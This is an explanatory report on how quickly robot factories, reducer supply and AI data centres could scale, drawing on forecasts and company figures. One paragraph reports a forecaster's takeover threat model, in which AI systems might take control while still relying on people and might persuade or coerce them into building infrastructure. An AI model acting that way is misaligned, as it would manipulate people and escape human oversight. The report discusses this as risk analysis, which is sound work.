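# How fast robots and AI data centres can be built, and when robots would build more robots than humans do

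## What is being forecast and the terms it needs

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which are buildings full of servers and their cooling and electrical equipment. To do manual work, an AI system also needs a robot to control. Some robots are arms bolted to a factory floor. Others are humanoids, which have arms and legs and could in principle work wherever a person can. Forecasters want to know how fast the world could make more robots and data centres, and when robots would take over most of that work from people.

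A company can copy a trained AI model onto another server in minutes, but it can't copy a robot that way. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine a sudden leap in ability that leaves humanoids able to do most manual jobs. They point out that workers would still have to make each robot from physical components in a factory, and that for most kinds of robot somebody would have to build extra factories first. Servers also have to be built, and each one needs chips from a chip plant, a building to house it and a supply of electricity.

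How long people take to build new capacity is a separate question from when machines will take over the making of machines. Denain and Rivière deal almost entirely with human-run expansion. They assume ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers throughout, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots, because these would matter only once many capable robots were already at work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts with an economy in which machines can do all the work and asks how fast it could expand. Binder uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. A growth rate for human-run factories can differ greatly from one for fully automated factories without either being wrong.

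### Stocks, flows and doubling times

The stock of robots is the number that exist at a given moment, and the flow is the number made per year. Suppose a country has 1,000 robots, its factories make 100 a year, and 40 a year wear out. The stock grows by 60, or 6%, in the first year. If the factories double their output to 200 the next year and 40 robots again wear out, the flow rises by 100%, but the stock grows by only 160, or about 15%.

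According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), the industry's trade body, factories installed more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and the stock in operation rose 9% to 5 million. The stock therefore grew by a little over 400,000, so roughly three in ten of the new robots replaced old ones that left service.

Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. If a quantity grows at a continuous rate of g per year, meaning that the growth compounds at every moment, its doubling time in years is ln 2/g, or about 0.693/g. Growth of 9% over a year corresponds to a continuous rate of about 0.086 and a doubling time of about eight years. A quantity that doubles every year has a g of about 0.693, and one that doubles every six months has a g of about 1.39 and grows fourfold in a year.

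Any claim about doubling should specify what doubles. Denain and Rivière give doubling times for annual production, which is a flow. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the time to double the number of robots in the world, which is a stock. If production grows at a constant rate g and a fraction d of the stock wears out each year, the stock approaches production divided by (g + d), so in the long run both grow at g and have the same doubling time.

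The stock of robots can take years to catch up with growth in production, though. If there are 1,000 robots that never wear out, and production is 10, 20, 40 and 80 in successive years, production has doubled three times but the stock has reached only 1,150. If production keeps doubling, the stock does not pass 2,000 until the seventh year, when production is 640. Production of a new kind of robot can therefore grow very fast while the workforce looks much as it did before.

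### Time to build and lead time

Time to build runs from the start of work on a factory, data centre or power plant to its first useful output. Lead time runs from ordering something to having it in use, so it also includes the queues, permits and negotiation before construction. Suppose a firm orders a robot factory, spends eight months on land and permits, and then takes ten months to put up the building, install the machines and produce the first robot. The time to build is ten months and the lead time is eighteen. If land and permits took only four months, the lead time would fall to fourteen months, but the time to build would still be ten.

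A queue of orders can make delivery take much longer than production. A supplier may need two months to make a machine tool but have ten months of earlier orders to fill, so the customer waits a year. A surge in demand lengthens that wait even if the supplier works as fast as before.

The gap between the two measures can be large. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, American chip plants took around two and a half years to build in the 2010s, while federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years over much of the same decade. Epoch AI expects such reviews to be less of an obstacle in the current political climate. Some of these waits can also overlap, since a company can apply for permits before it has raised the money.

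The start and end of a lead time are both hard to define. Epoch AI measures a chip plant's lead time from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for the plant, which is a vague starting point. The end could be anywhere between the first chips, many of which may be faulty, and production at full capacity. Two careful analysts can therefore report quite different lead times for the same plant.

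### Why robots and data centres belong in one account

Robots and servers are both capital goods, which are things that people or firms use to produce other things. Machine tools, factories, power plants and bakers' ovens are also capital goods. A robot that moves parts around a warehouse is a capital good, but a robot vacuum cleaner in someone's flat is a consumer good.

The label matters because it leaves out workers. Binder observes that nobody can manufacture a new workforce, however cheap machines become, and this has always limited physical production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the same limit. Machines have taken over many tasks that once used a lot of labour, but human labour has always complemented them, so as machines accumulate, there are eventually too few people to work with them. A workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists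 gains little from an eleventh lathe unless it comes with a robot that can run it. Once robots and chips can do the machinist's job, industry can manufacture workers as well as machines.

A robot worker has two parts, a body and the computing that controls it. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that every automated worker needs computing power, whether its job is physical or mental. Too few servers would leave a large fleet of capable robots without enough computing to control it, much as a factory can be short of electricity.

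Data centres need skilled workers to build them. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate from IBEW, the American electricians' union, that electrical work makes up 45% to 70% of the cost of constructing a data centre. The union has an interest in a high number, and the range is wide, but other accounts also describe a shortage of workers. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that data-centre projects are driving up wages for the skilled trades and raising costs for homes and businesses. Smith, in *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?*, a summary for the Washington think tank CSIS, says that only skilled tradespeople can wire, commission or inspect these buildings.

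Robots have begun to do a little of this work. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026), a trade press article, describes fleets of drilling robots that speed up work on the concrete slab. Drilling is a much simpler task than wiring a building, but other robots may depend on the data centres that these robots help build.

Robots and data centres also compete for materials and electricity. A humanoid uses much the same materials as a car: steel, aluminium, copper, plastics and electronics. A data centre needs a building, cooling, networking and heavy power equipment as well as its servers. On the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a working robot draws about 1 kilowatt and a server with eight AI chips draws about 12. S&P Global's *'Substantial Shortfall' in Copper Supply Widens* (2026) lists AI data centres and humanoid robots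 as separate new sources of demand for copper, and reports that a new copper mine takes 17 years on average to go from discovery to production. Several mining companies, which could benefit from expectations of scarcity, supported that study. Even so, forecasting robots and data centres separately risks counting the same copper and power twice.

### The loop, and the people in it

These pieces form a loop. Mines and refineries supply metal and other materials. Factories turn them into motors, gears, chips and other parts, and other factories assemble the parts into robots and machine tools. Construction crews use machines to build more factories, along with the power plants and data centres that serve them. Some of the new robots then work in the mines, in the factories and on the building sites, so the cycle starts again with more machines.

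Forethought describes a range of machines, spread over many factories, that can reproduce only as a group. Each makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Many of them would look nothing like a person.

If people build one robot factory a year, there are four after four years. If the robots from each factory can build another factory in a year without human help, the count doubles every year, from one to two, then four, then eight. If each factory takes two years to build, the count doubles every two years instead. Build time therefore still matters after robots take over construction, because it determines how fast the number of factories doubles.

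People currently work at nearly every point in the loop. Robotic arms already help to make other robots, as Denain and Rivière note, but people do much of the surrounding work and direct the whole process. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, says that even almost fully automated factories have someone who picks things up and puts them down. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, mentions mining, logging and climbing telephone poles to replace cables. A robot might do 99% of such a job, but somebody has to be on site, at a mine in Chile for example, to do the remaining 1%. Lee suspects that most routine tasks in chip plants already run without people, who are left with repairs and work that depends on knowledge of individual machines that experts find hard to write down.

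In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes asking how much a sector's output would fall if all the people were removed. In every major sector today, it would fall by 100%, because the machines would sit idle. If farmers instead lost their tractors and other equipment, Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other, so we can't tell from either one whether people or machines do most of the work. A forecaster therefore has to specify whether the forecast is for the point at which robots supply more than half of the labour in new robots or the point at which they need no human labour at all, and the choice makes a large difference.

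MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the change to begin gradually, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. AI systems could speed this up by designing the robots and managing the human workers who make them. Machines would then direct much of the loop while people still did much of its physical work.

### Why the date matters

As long as the loop needs people at every stage, the supply of workers limits how far it can grow. Once it no longer does, the limit is how fast machines can make more machines. The economy could grow at very different rates under these two limits, so an economic forecast depends heavily on when the limit changes. The timing also affects research. Forethought points out that some technologies may not advance much faster until there is more physical infrastructure for experiments.

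Governments have a more immediate reason to care. Military power rests on industrial capacity, and a country that automated its industry first could pull away from larger rivals. Binder calculates that if output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. This makes the strong assumption that the rival cannot buy or copy the machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry particularly about authoritarian states, which may be able to reinvest more of their output and may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. Binder also worries that rulers who need neither taxpayers nor soldiers have less reason to listen to their citizens.

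In January 2026 Cotra proposed forecasting when a population of AI systems would have enough chips, power plants, robots and other infrastructure to keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. This milestone matters for the risk of human extinction because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also bring about their own end, with nobody left to maintain the power supply. Cotra still sees risk in the period before the milestone, because AI systems might take control while they relied on people for key physical tasks, and might persuade or coerce people into building what they lacked.

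The milestone also depends on what people have installed. An AI model might be able to run and repair a power plant through robots, but if human crews still do that work, the robots it needs may not be there. Lee doubts that the physical side will move quickly, and cites Starship's delivery robots, which are simple boxes on wheels that carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, Lee saw them working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee could not say exactly why, but suspected some mix of repairs, the human labour needed for maintenance, and thin profit margins.

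## How long it takes to build and start a robot factory

To make more robots than its existing production lines allow, a company needs a site, permission to build, a building, equipment and workers. It then has to get the new line working reliably and bring it up to the planned rate. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 months at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. They estimate that refitting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. These estimates cover the time until production starts and exclude the time it then takes to reach full output.

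### The stages and how they overlap

A company needs land and permits before it can pour foundations, but while it waits it can design the plant, order machines and start recruiting. It can also avoid most of the wait by renting a finished building. Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, owned no land or buildings at the end of 2025, according to its share prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026). Between February and May of that year, it began leases on five buildings at one address, with about 26,700 square metres of floor space. They made up nearly three-quarters of its production space, which also housed research and offices. Unitree made 545 humanoids in 2024 and 5,716 in 2025, so a company that rents can grow very fast while its output is still small.

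Tesla is building a new factory in Texas to make Optimus, its humanoid robot. Zhou (2026), in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*, reports that work began on newly cleared ground at the end of March 2026. Aerial video from September, nearly six months later, showed most of the main steel in place and several floors at the concrete stage.

Suppliers can make the production equipment while builders work on the shell, if the company orders it early enough. How long the equipment takes to make depends heavily on how automated the factory will be. Chen (2026), in *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*, describes a building for joint motors with one or two new automated lines. People at old-fashioned winding machines, which wrap copper wire around a motor's core, fill the rest of the floor. All of Unitree's machinery had a book value of about $1.7 million at the end of 2025,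 or about $50 for each robot it made that year. Labour is only 8% of what the robots cost to make, so automation can't save much money. Unitree expects a new motor line to cut the labour in each motor by 57% but the cost of one robot model by just 1.7%. Unitree needs to order so little machinery that it can expand mainly by hiring.

Once the machines are in place, engineers have to qualify the line, which means showing that it can make good robots consistently. This is hard because each robot passes through many stages, and any of them can introduce a fault. Supercar Blondie's *China's new factory is producing one humanoid robot every 30 minutes* describes a line, opened by Leju Robotics and a partner, that takes each robot through 24 stages and 77 inspection checks. If each of 24 stages goes right 99% of the time, only about 79% of the robots will come through without a fault (0.99²⁴), and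 workers will have to repair or scrap the rest. At 99.9% per stage, the figure rises to about 98%. Engineers can find many of these faults only by running the real machines with real parts, so most of this work has to wait for installation.

Hiring and training can overlap with almost all of the earlier steps. Denain and Rivière think most jobs in a robot factory don't need advanced skills, so workers could train during construction.

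In a hypothetical schedule for a robot factory, permits take three months, construction six, equipment delivery eight, installation two, qualification three and training three. Done one after another, these stages would take 25 months. If the company ordered equipment and trained workers during the nine months of permits and construction, it would need only five more months for installation and qualification, or 14 in total. Faster delivery would save no time, because the equipment would already arrive a month before the building was ready. Finishing the building a month sooner would save a month, but finishing it any earlier would save no more, because the equipment would not have arrived.

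Ordering equipment before the permits arrive is also risky, since a company that never gets them has nowhere to put the machines. The fastest schedules therefore depend on companies being willing to risk wasting money. Tesla said on its second-quarter investor call that it would accept slightly lower efficiency in return for speed, according to StatementDog's summary, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

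### What car plants suggest

Robot factories are so new that few build times are available, so Denain and Rivière rely mostly on car plants, where assembly is mechanically similar. Their best case is Tesla's plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months. But companies make trial cars well before steady production, partly to find problems with the production line. Their estimate of six to nine months also assumes massive demand and unlimited money. It is a reasonable guess at what China could do in a hurry, but I wouldn't expect every plant to match it.

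Their example of a refit is Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which has 3 million square feet of floor. They say converting it from petrol to electric vehicles takes eight to ten months. A refit saves the most time where new construction is slow, because the building already has permits, power and often a trained workforce. It saves less in China, where a new plant can go up about as quickly.

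Tesla has since replaced car lines at its Fremont, California, factory with lines for its humanoid robot, Optimus. It stopped making the Model S and Model X there in early May 2026 and moved workers and engineers from those cars to the robot programme, according to Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026). By the time of Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), it had removed the old lines and was installing the first Optimus lines. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that Tesla announced the start of production on 21 October and described it as an "Early Ramp". The refit therefore took less than six months, slightly faster than Denain and Rivière's range.

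Two things complicate that comparison. Musk announced the plan several months before the car lines closed, so the lead time was longer than the refit. According to Lambert, Tesla was also already building several hundred robots a week in August, before it announced production on the new lines. Counting those robots as the first useful output gives an even shorter time to build.

### Floor space and workers for 10 million robots a year

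Denain and Rivière also estimate how many factories the world would need to make 10 million humanoids a year. They start with RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics, which aims to make 10,000 robots a year there. They assume this target is somewhat high and use 60% of it, or 6,000 robots a year. That is about 0.09 robots per square foot, close to a car factory's 0.1 vehicles per square foot.

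At that density, 10 million robots a year would need around 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building all 20 at once would take 40,000 people, at 2,000 per plant. Battery plants need about as many people to run as to build, and car plants need two to three times as many, so Denain and Rivière allow for 40,000 to 120,000 operators.

The weak point is that RoboFab has never made 6,000 robots in a year. Denain and Rivière themselves estimate that it makes 150 to 500 a year, or 0.002 to 0.007 per square foot. At that rate, making ten million robots a year would take 1.4 to 4.7 billion square feet of floor, 12 to 40 times as much as if RoboFab made 6,000 a year.

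RoboFab's low output probably has more to do with a lack of orders than a lack of space. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots. Agility may have built robots that it did not sell, so these figures don't show how many it made. Agility has an order from a single related party for 1,000 robots, to ship in 2027. Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026) describes Agility's orders, worth more than $300 million, as conditional. If RoboFab made all 1,000 robots in one year, its density would still be about a sixth of the one in the calculation.

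Unitree offers a better test because it has real output. It leased about 36,700 square metres (395,000 square feet) for production, research and offices, and made 31,748 robots in 2025. That is 0.08 robots per square foot, close to Denain and Rivière's figure. This may be too high for a factory making adult-sized humanoids, because 82% of Unitree's robots were four-legged, most of its humanoids are smaller than an adult, and it pays other firms to do some of the machining and moulding. It could instead be too low, because part of the space was offices and laboratories and some leases began only in the spring.

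UBTech, another Chinese company, has a plant for industrial humanoids in Liuzhou. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) puts it at 14,000 square metres with a capacity of 10,000 robots a year, or 0.07 robots a year per square foot. That capacity is again a plan, as the plant started production only in September 2026. So 0.09 looks achievable for small robots. Car plants manage a similar density with a much bigger product, so I see no strong reason why larger robots should need vastly more room, though nobody has yet shown this density for full-size humanoids.

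The estimate of the number of operators is less reliable. Agility plans 500 staff for its 70,000-square-foot RoboFab, and at that ratio 110 million square feet would need almost 790,000 people. That is more than six times the top of the range based on car plants. Denain and Rivière note that this total is above the range, but not that it is so far above it. They expect larger plants to need fewer people per robot.

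Unitree's accounts suggest that Denain and Rivière are right about this. Its direct labour, including outsourced assemblers, cost around 54 million yuan in 2025. Assuming a worker costs 100,000 yuan a year, that would pay for about 540 people, who each made nearly 60 robots. At that rate, making ten million robots a year would take about 170,000 people. This is above Denain and Rivière's range, but not far above it, although a full-size humanoid would presumably take more work than a robot dog.

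### Why rated capacity is not production

A plant's rated capacity is what it should make if the line runs at its designed speed for the planned number of hours. At UBTech's plant a robot leaves the line every 10 minutes, so 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour days. If the line stood still for a fifth of that time and one robot in ten failed its final inspection, the plant would make only 7,200 working robots. Running day and night all year, the line could in theory make more than 52,000, if UBTech could find the parts, workers and buyers. A capacity figure therefore means little unless you know the number of shifts it assumes, and adding shifts can raise output without a new building.

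Some published figures are inconsistent. Figure, a Californian company, raised production from one humanoid a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Humanoid Intel's *Figure AI's BotQ Is Now Building One Humanoid Per Hour* explains that Figure rebuilt its line around software that coordinates more than 150 workstations, tracks the origin of each part and catches faults during assembly. Video Highlight's *Humanoid Robot Factories Now Build One Per Hour*, a summary of a video, gives the plant's capacity as 12,000 robots a year, but one an hour is only 8,760 a year even if the line never stops, and 2,000 if it runs a single eight-hour shift on 250 days a year.

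Tesla warns in its updates that installed capacity is not the current production rate, and lists equipment uptime, component supply, stoppages for upgrades and regulation among the reasons. The difference can be large at its car plants. Tesla says the Fremont line it removed to make room for Optimus had an installed capacity of 100,000 cars a year, and its Cybertruck line has a capacity of more than 125,000. In the four quarters to March 2026, Tesla made about 50,500 vehicles of all models other than the Model 3 and Model Y, so output was at most about 22% of the two lines' combined capacity. The Model 3 and Model Y, which sell well and which Tesla has made for years, reached about 78% over the same period.

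For humanoids the difference is usually much larger. The Chinese company AgiBot is one of the few to have published large production numbers. It had built 20,000 robots by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Financial Times' *Will investors embrace China's humanoid robot champion?* puts its 2025 shipments at more than 5,000. Unitree put its own total at about 18,000 by August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

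| Company | Announced capacity or target | Reported output |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 1 million a year for Optimus 3; 10 million for Optimus 4 in Texas (StatementDog) | Several hundred a week in August 2026 (Lambert) |
| Figure | 12,000 a year (Video Highlight) | More than 350 third-generation robots delivered (Video Highlight) |
| Agility | 10,000 a year (Denain and Rivière) | 150 to 500 a year (Denain and Rivière) |
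| UBTech | 10,000 a year at Liuzhou (Gasgoo) | 1,079 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 (Unitree) |
| Unitree | No fixed design capacity (Unitree) | 5,716 humanoids in 2025 (Unitree) |
| AgiBot | No capacity given with its October 2026 figures (Global Times) | 9,700 shipped in the first half of 2026 (Global Times) |

Unitree says it has no fixed capacity because it can move workers between product lines as orders change. If its total is right, it made roughly 11,700 humanoids in the first seven and a half months of 2026, about twice as many as in the whole of 2025. Gasgoo gives 6,500 for 2025, but Unitree's prospectus gives a lower figure. I would trust the prospectus, because Unitree's directors accept legal responsibility for it.

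Tesla has the widest gap between plan and output. At 400 robots a week it would make about 21,000 a year, or 2% of its target for Optimus 3. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed both of its Optimus sites as under construction and gave no installed capacity for either, and the company did the same in July. Musk had also predicted 5,000 robots for 2025, which Tesla was unlikely to have reached, according to Techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 Tesla was still making a few dozen a week, or about 2,000 a year.

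Weak demand explains part of the shortfall across the industry. Three-quarters of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from research and education, and less than 5% from factories and other industrial work, according to Chen. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reports that mass production in China is running ahead of proven demand. Tesla keeps most of its robots for testing, training and data collection. Musk has said that shipments to customers could be ready in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). If robots suddenly became much more useful, companies could start by using the spare capacity in their existing factories, which would take less time than building new ones.

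Tesla's problems at Fremont suggest that this would not be easy either. Lambert describes fragile hands, parts that do not line up during assembly, and suppliers that struggle to maintain quality as volumes rise. Tesla's managers want more than 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026 and eventually about 20,000. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 takes a little over four doublings, or about 13 months if output doubles every three months. Figure's output doubled about every 26 days during its fastest growth, but it started from one robot a day, a rate at which a few improvements could make a large difference.

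Musk expects Optimus to be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled up. On the second-quarter call, in remarks reproduced by AllMind, he said that electric carmakers could at least buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, but everything in the robot is new, so Tesla has had to create the supply chain or make the parts itself. Dolphin Research reports Tesla's estimate that the robot has about 10,000 unique parts, and the part in slowest supply will limit how fast the whole line can run.

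## Parts supply and the growth of robot output

Robot makers often depend on the same few kinds of supplier, so a shortage of one part can hold back the whole industry. How soon that happens depends on how many robots companies already make and how fast that number is growing. Denain and Rivière estimate 2025 production for five kinds of robot, with doubling times based on the trend from 2022 to 2025.

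| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots, or robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. The market-research firm IDC counted 6.17 million robot vacuums in the second quarter of 2025, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Global smart vacuum market grows 20.5% in Q2*. That is a rate of about 25 million a year. Businesses bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,000 moved goods, according to IFR (2026). Even if all the professional robots ran on wheels, they would be less than 1% of the wheeled total.

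### Why the humanoid trend is unreliable

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would pass 65 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière get about 75 million from their own extrapolation, but they call it much more speculative than their extrapolations for other robots. One problem is that production is starting from a tiny base, and it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. The other is that most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so people have mainly bought them for research or marketing, and those sales are a poor guide to how many a warehouse would want.

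They still treat the trend as some evidence. Companies have hardly begun to invest in automated lines and better supply chains for humanoids because demand hasn't required it, and those investments could keep growth going for a while.

Most humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were still for uses other than production work. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that entertainment, research and the recording of training data accounted for more than 60% of shipments in that period. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing and logistics for 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. IDC, which groups the uses differently, found that research and education, performances and government data-collection centres fell from 83.8% of shipments in 2025 to 69% in the first half of 2026, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026).

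Even a robot sold to a business may not do much work. In ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here*, Lily Ottinger says commercial users are a growing part of Unitree's customer base, but that most seem to have the robots dance. Counterpoint Research had earlier forecast, in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of installations in 2027. For that to happen, the shares Counterpoint found in 2026 would have to change very quickly.

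### What the 2026 counts add

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids companies ship. For 2025, Counterpoint counted 16,000, the same figure as Denain and Rivière's. IDC counted about 18,000, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*, while Fortune (2026) reports that Omdia, another research firm, counted just over 13,000.

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 are further apart. The lowest is about 19,100, in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Counterpoint estimates more than 22,000 and IDC nearly 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry committee's figure of more than 40,000 for China alone.

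The 40,000 figure looks too high. By Counterpoint's count, the five largest makers, all Chinese, shipped about 19,000 robots, and every other company in the world shipped only about 3,000 in total. For the 40,000 figure to be right, smaller Chinese companies alone would have had to ship more than 20,000. Definitions could explain some of the difference, since each tracker has to decide whether to count small, cheap models for children and two-armed machines on wheels. Trackers disagree even about the largest company, AgiBot. Counterpoint credits it with 9,700 robots, but IDC's figure is a little over 8,600, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

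Measuring growth within one tracker's figures is safer than comparing different trackers. Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026 was nearly four times its count a year earlier, which means doubling about every six months. Its newest figures, in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), put shipments above 16,000 in the third quarter and above 38,000 for the first nine months. Shipments therefore averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half, and rose about 45% in the four and a half months from the middle of that half to the middle of the third quarter. At that rate they would double about every eight months. Growth may be slowing, but one quarter of rounded figures is weak evidence.

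If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000 humanoids. Forecasts have tended to be too low. In July 2024 Omdia (2024) predicted 38,000 humanoids in 2030, and companies shipped that many in the first nine months of 2026. In April 2026 IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast more than 510,000 for 2030, and by late September IDC had raised that to more than 750,000. Even the new forecast implies that growth will slow a lot, because going from 54,000 to 750,000 in four years requires doubling only about once a year.

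Denain and Rivière consider the trend for quadrupeds more reliable because customers buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers have also cut prices to more than 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. An industry alliance's estimate of 82,000 quadrupeds for 2025, published on CNMRA's website, is close to theirs. Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* gives a combined figure of fewer than 53,000 humanoids and quadrupeds. That seems low, since Unitree alone made almost 32,000.

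IDC counts more than 49,000 quadruped robots shipped in the first half of 2026, up 92.5% on a year earlier, while Counterpoint counts nearly 35,000. Both figures come from 金融界's *上半年全球四足机器人出货量加速增长，行业应用成核心引擎，全年出货量预计首破9万台* (2026), a machine-written summary. IDC's growth rate implies a doubling time of almost 13 months, a little slower than the earlier trend. Yicai Global's *Industrial-Grade Robodogs Make Up 40% of Global Shipments in First Half* reports that about 40% of the robot dogs shipped went to industrial users, which means that many more robot dogs than humanoids already do paid work.

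Installations of robotic arms grew faster in 2025 than their eight-year doubling time would suggest, but nearly all the growth came from China. According to the figures in IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, installations rose 20% to 354,000 in China and stayed at roughly 246,000 elsewhere. The IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that rate, they would double only about every ten years.

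### How many robots the parts would allow

To see which parts would run out first, Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number that one robot needs. This gives the most robots that could be built in a year if all of that output went into robots. The part that allows the fewest robots limits total production.

That part is the precision reducer, the compact gearbox in a robot joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer lowers the speed and raises the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, of three main types. Planetary reducers go in joints that bear heavy loads, such as the thighs. Suppliers make about 3 million a year and a humanoid needs 6, so they would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Suppliers make about 2 million a year and a humanoid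 needs 4, so these would also be enough for 500,000. Strain wave gears are more compact and fit in the wrists and fingers. Output of about 12 million a year would be enough for a million humanoids, which implies 12 in each.

| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year that current output would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Add force at load-bearing joints | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Add force at joints such as elbows | 500,000 |
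| Strain wave gears | Add force where space is tight | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | Measure the twisting force at a joint | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | Measure the angle of a joint | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | Turn rotation into a strong push in a straight line | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws and lead screws | Do the same job with simpler mechanisms | 2.5 million each |
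| Motion controllers | Direct the motors | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | Move the joints | 4.5 million |

Many other parts are plentiful, including cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

In 2025 the reducer ceiling was about 30 times humanoid production. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, about 64,000 robots a year, it is only eight times production. If production doubles every nine months, humanoid makers would need all of today's reducer output after three doublings, by late 2028. IDC's forecast for 2030 is above the ceiling, so it can come true only if suppliers expand.

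The practical limit is lower, because humanoids have to share these parts with other machines. The figures imply four planetary reducers in each quadruped, so 90,000 quadrupeds would use 360,000 and leave enough for 440,000 humanoids. Industrial arms are probably a bigger competitor. If each of the 600,000 arms installed in 2025 used just two cycloidal reducers, they would take 1.2 million of the 2 million, leaving enough for only 200,000 humanoids.

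The ceilings may also be too low. Suppliers publish little about how much they produce, so Denain and Rivière regard several of the production figures as lower bounds. Engineers could also redesign a joint to use a type of reducer that is easier to get.

Suppliers can build more capacity too. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them is far less demanding than making chips and doesn't require clean rooms. Chinese companies are already taking business from established Japanese suppliers by accepting lower margins and investing heavily. They also work close to the robot makers they supply, so they can change designs quickly. Denain and Rivière think that output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current expansion plans, and that a demand shock, a sudden jump in demand that makes producers expand as fast as they physically can, could raise it 10- to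 30-fold.

Todd reaches a more optimistic view in *How quickly could robots scale up?* by starting from how manufacturing costs fall as output grows. But in the first years of a shock, costs matter less than parts, because even buyers willing to pay almost anything can't get reducers that haven't been made yet.

### How better hands lower the ceiling

These calculations are for a fairly basic robot without very dexterous hands. Some companies want to build much better hands, which may need a separate actuator (a motor and the parts that turn its motion into useful force) for each finger joint. Denain and Rivière say Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand. They estimate that the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if much of the industry did the same. Tripling the number of every type of reducer in each robot would cut the ceiling from 500,000 humanoids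 to about 167,000.

The effect could be even larger for the smallest gears. If a humanoid used a strain wave gear in each of 100 finger actuators, as well as 12 elsewhere in its body, the current output of 12 million gears would be enough for only about 107,000 humanoids. Existing suppliers might not be able to make enough gears for even that many, because finger gears are much smaller than the ones they mostly make now.

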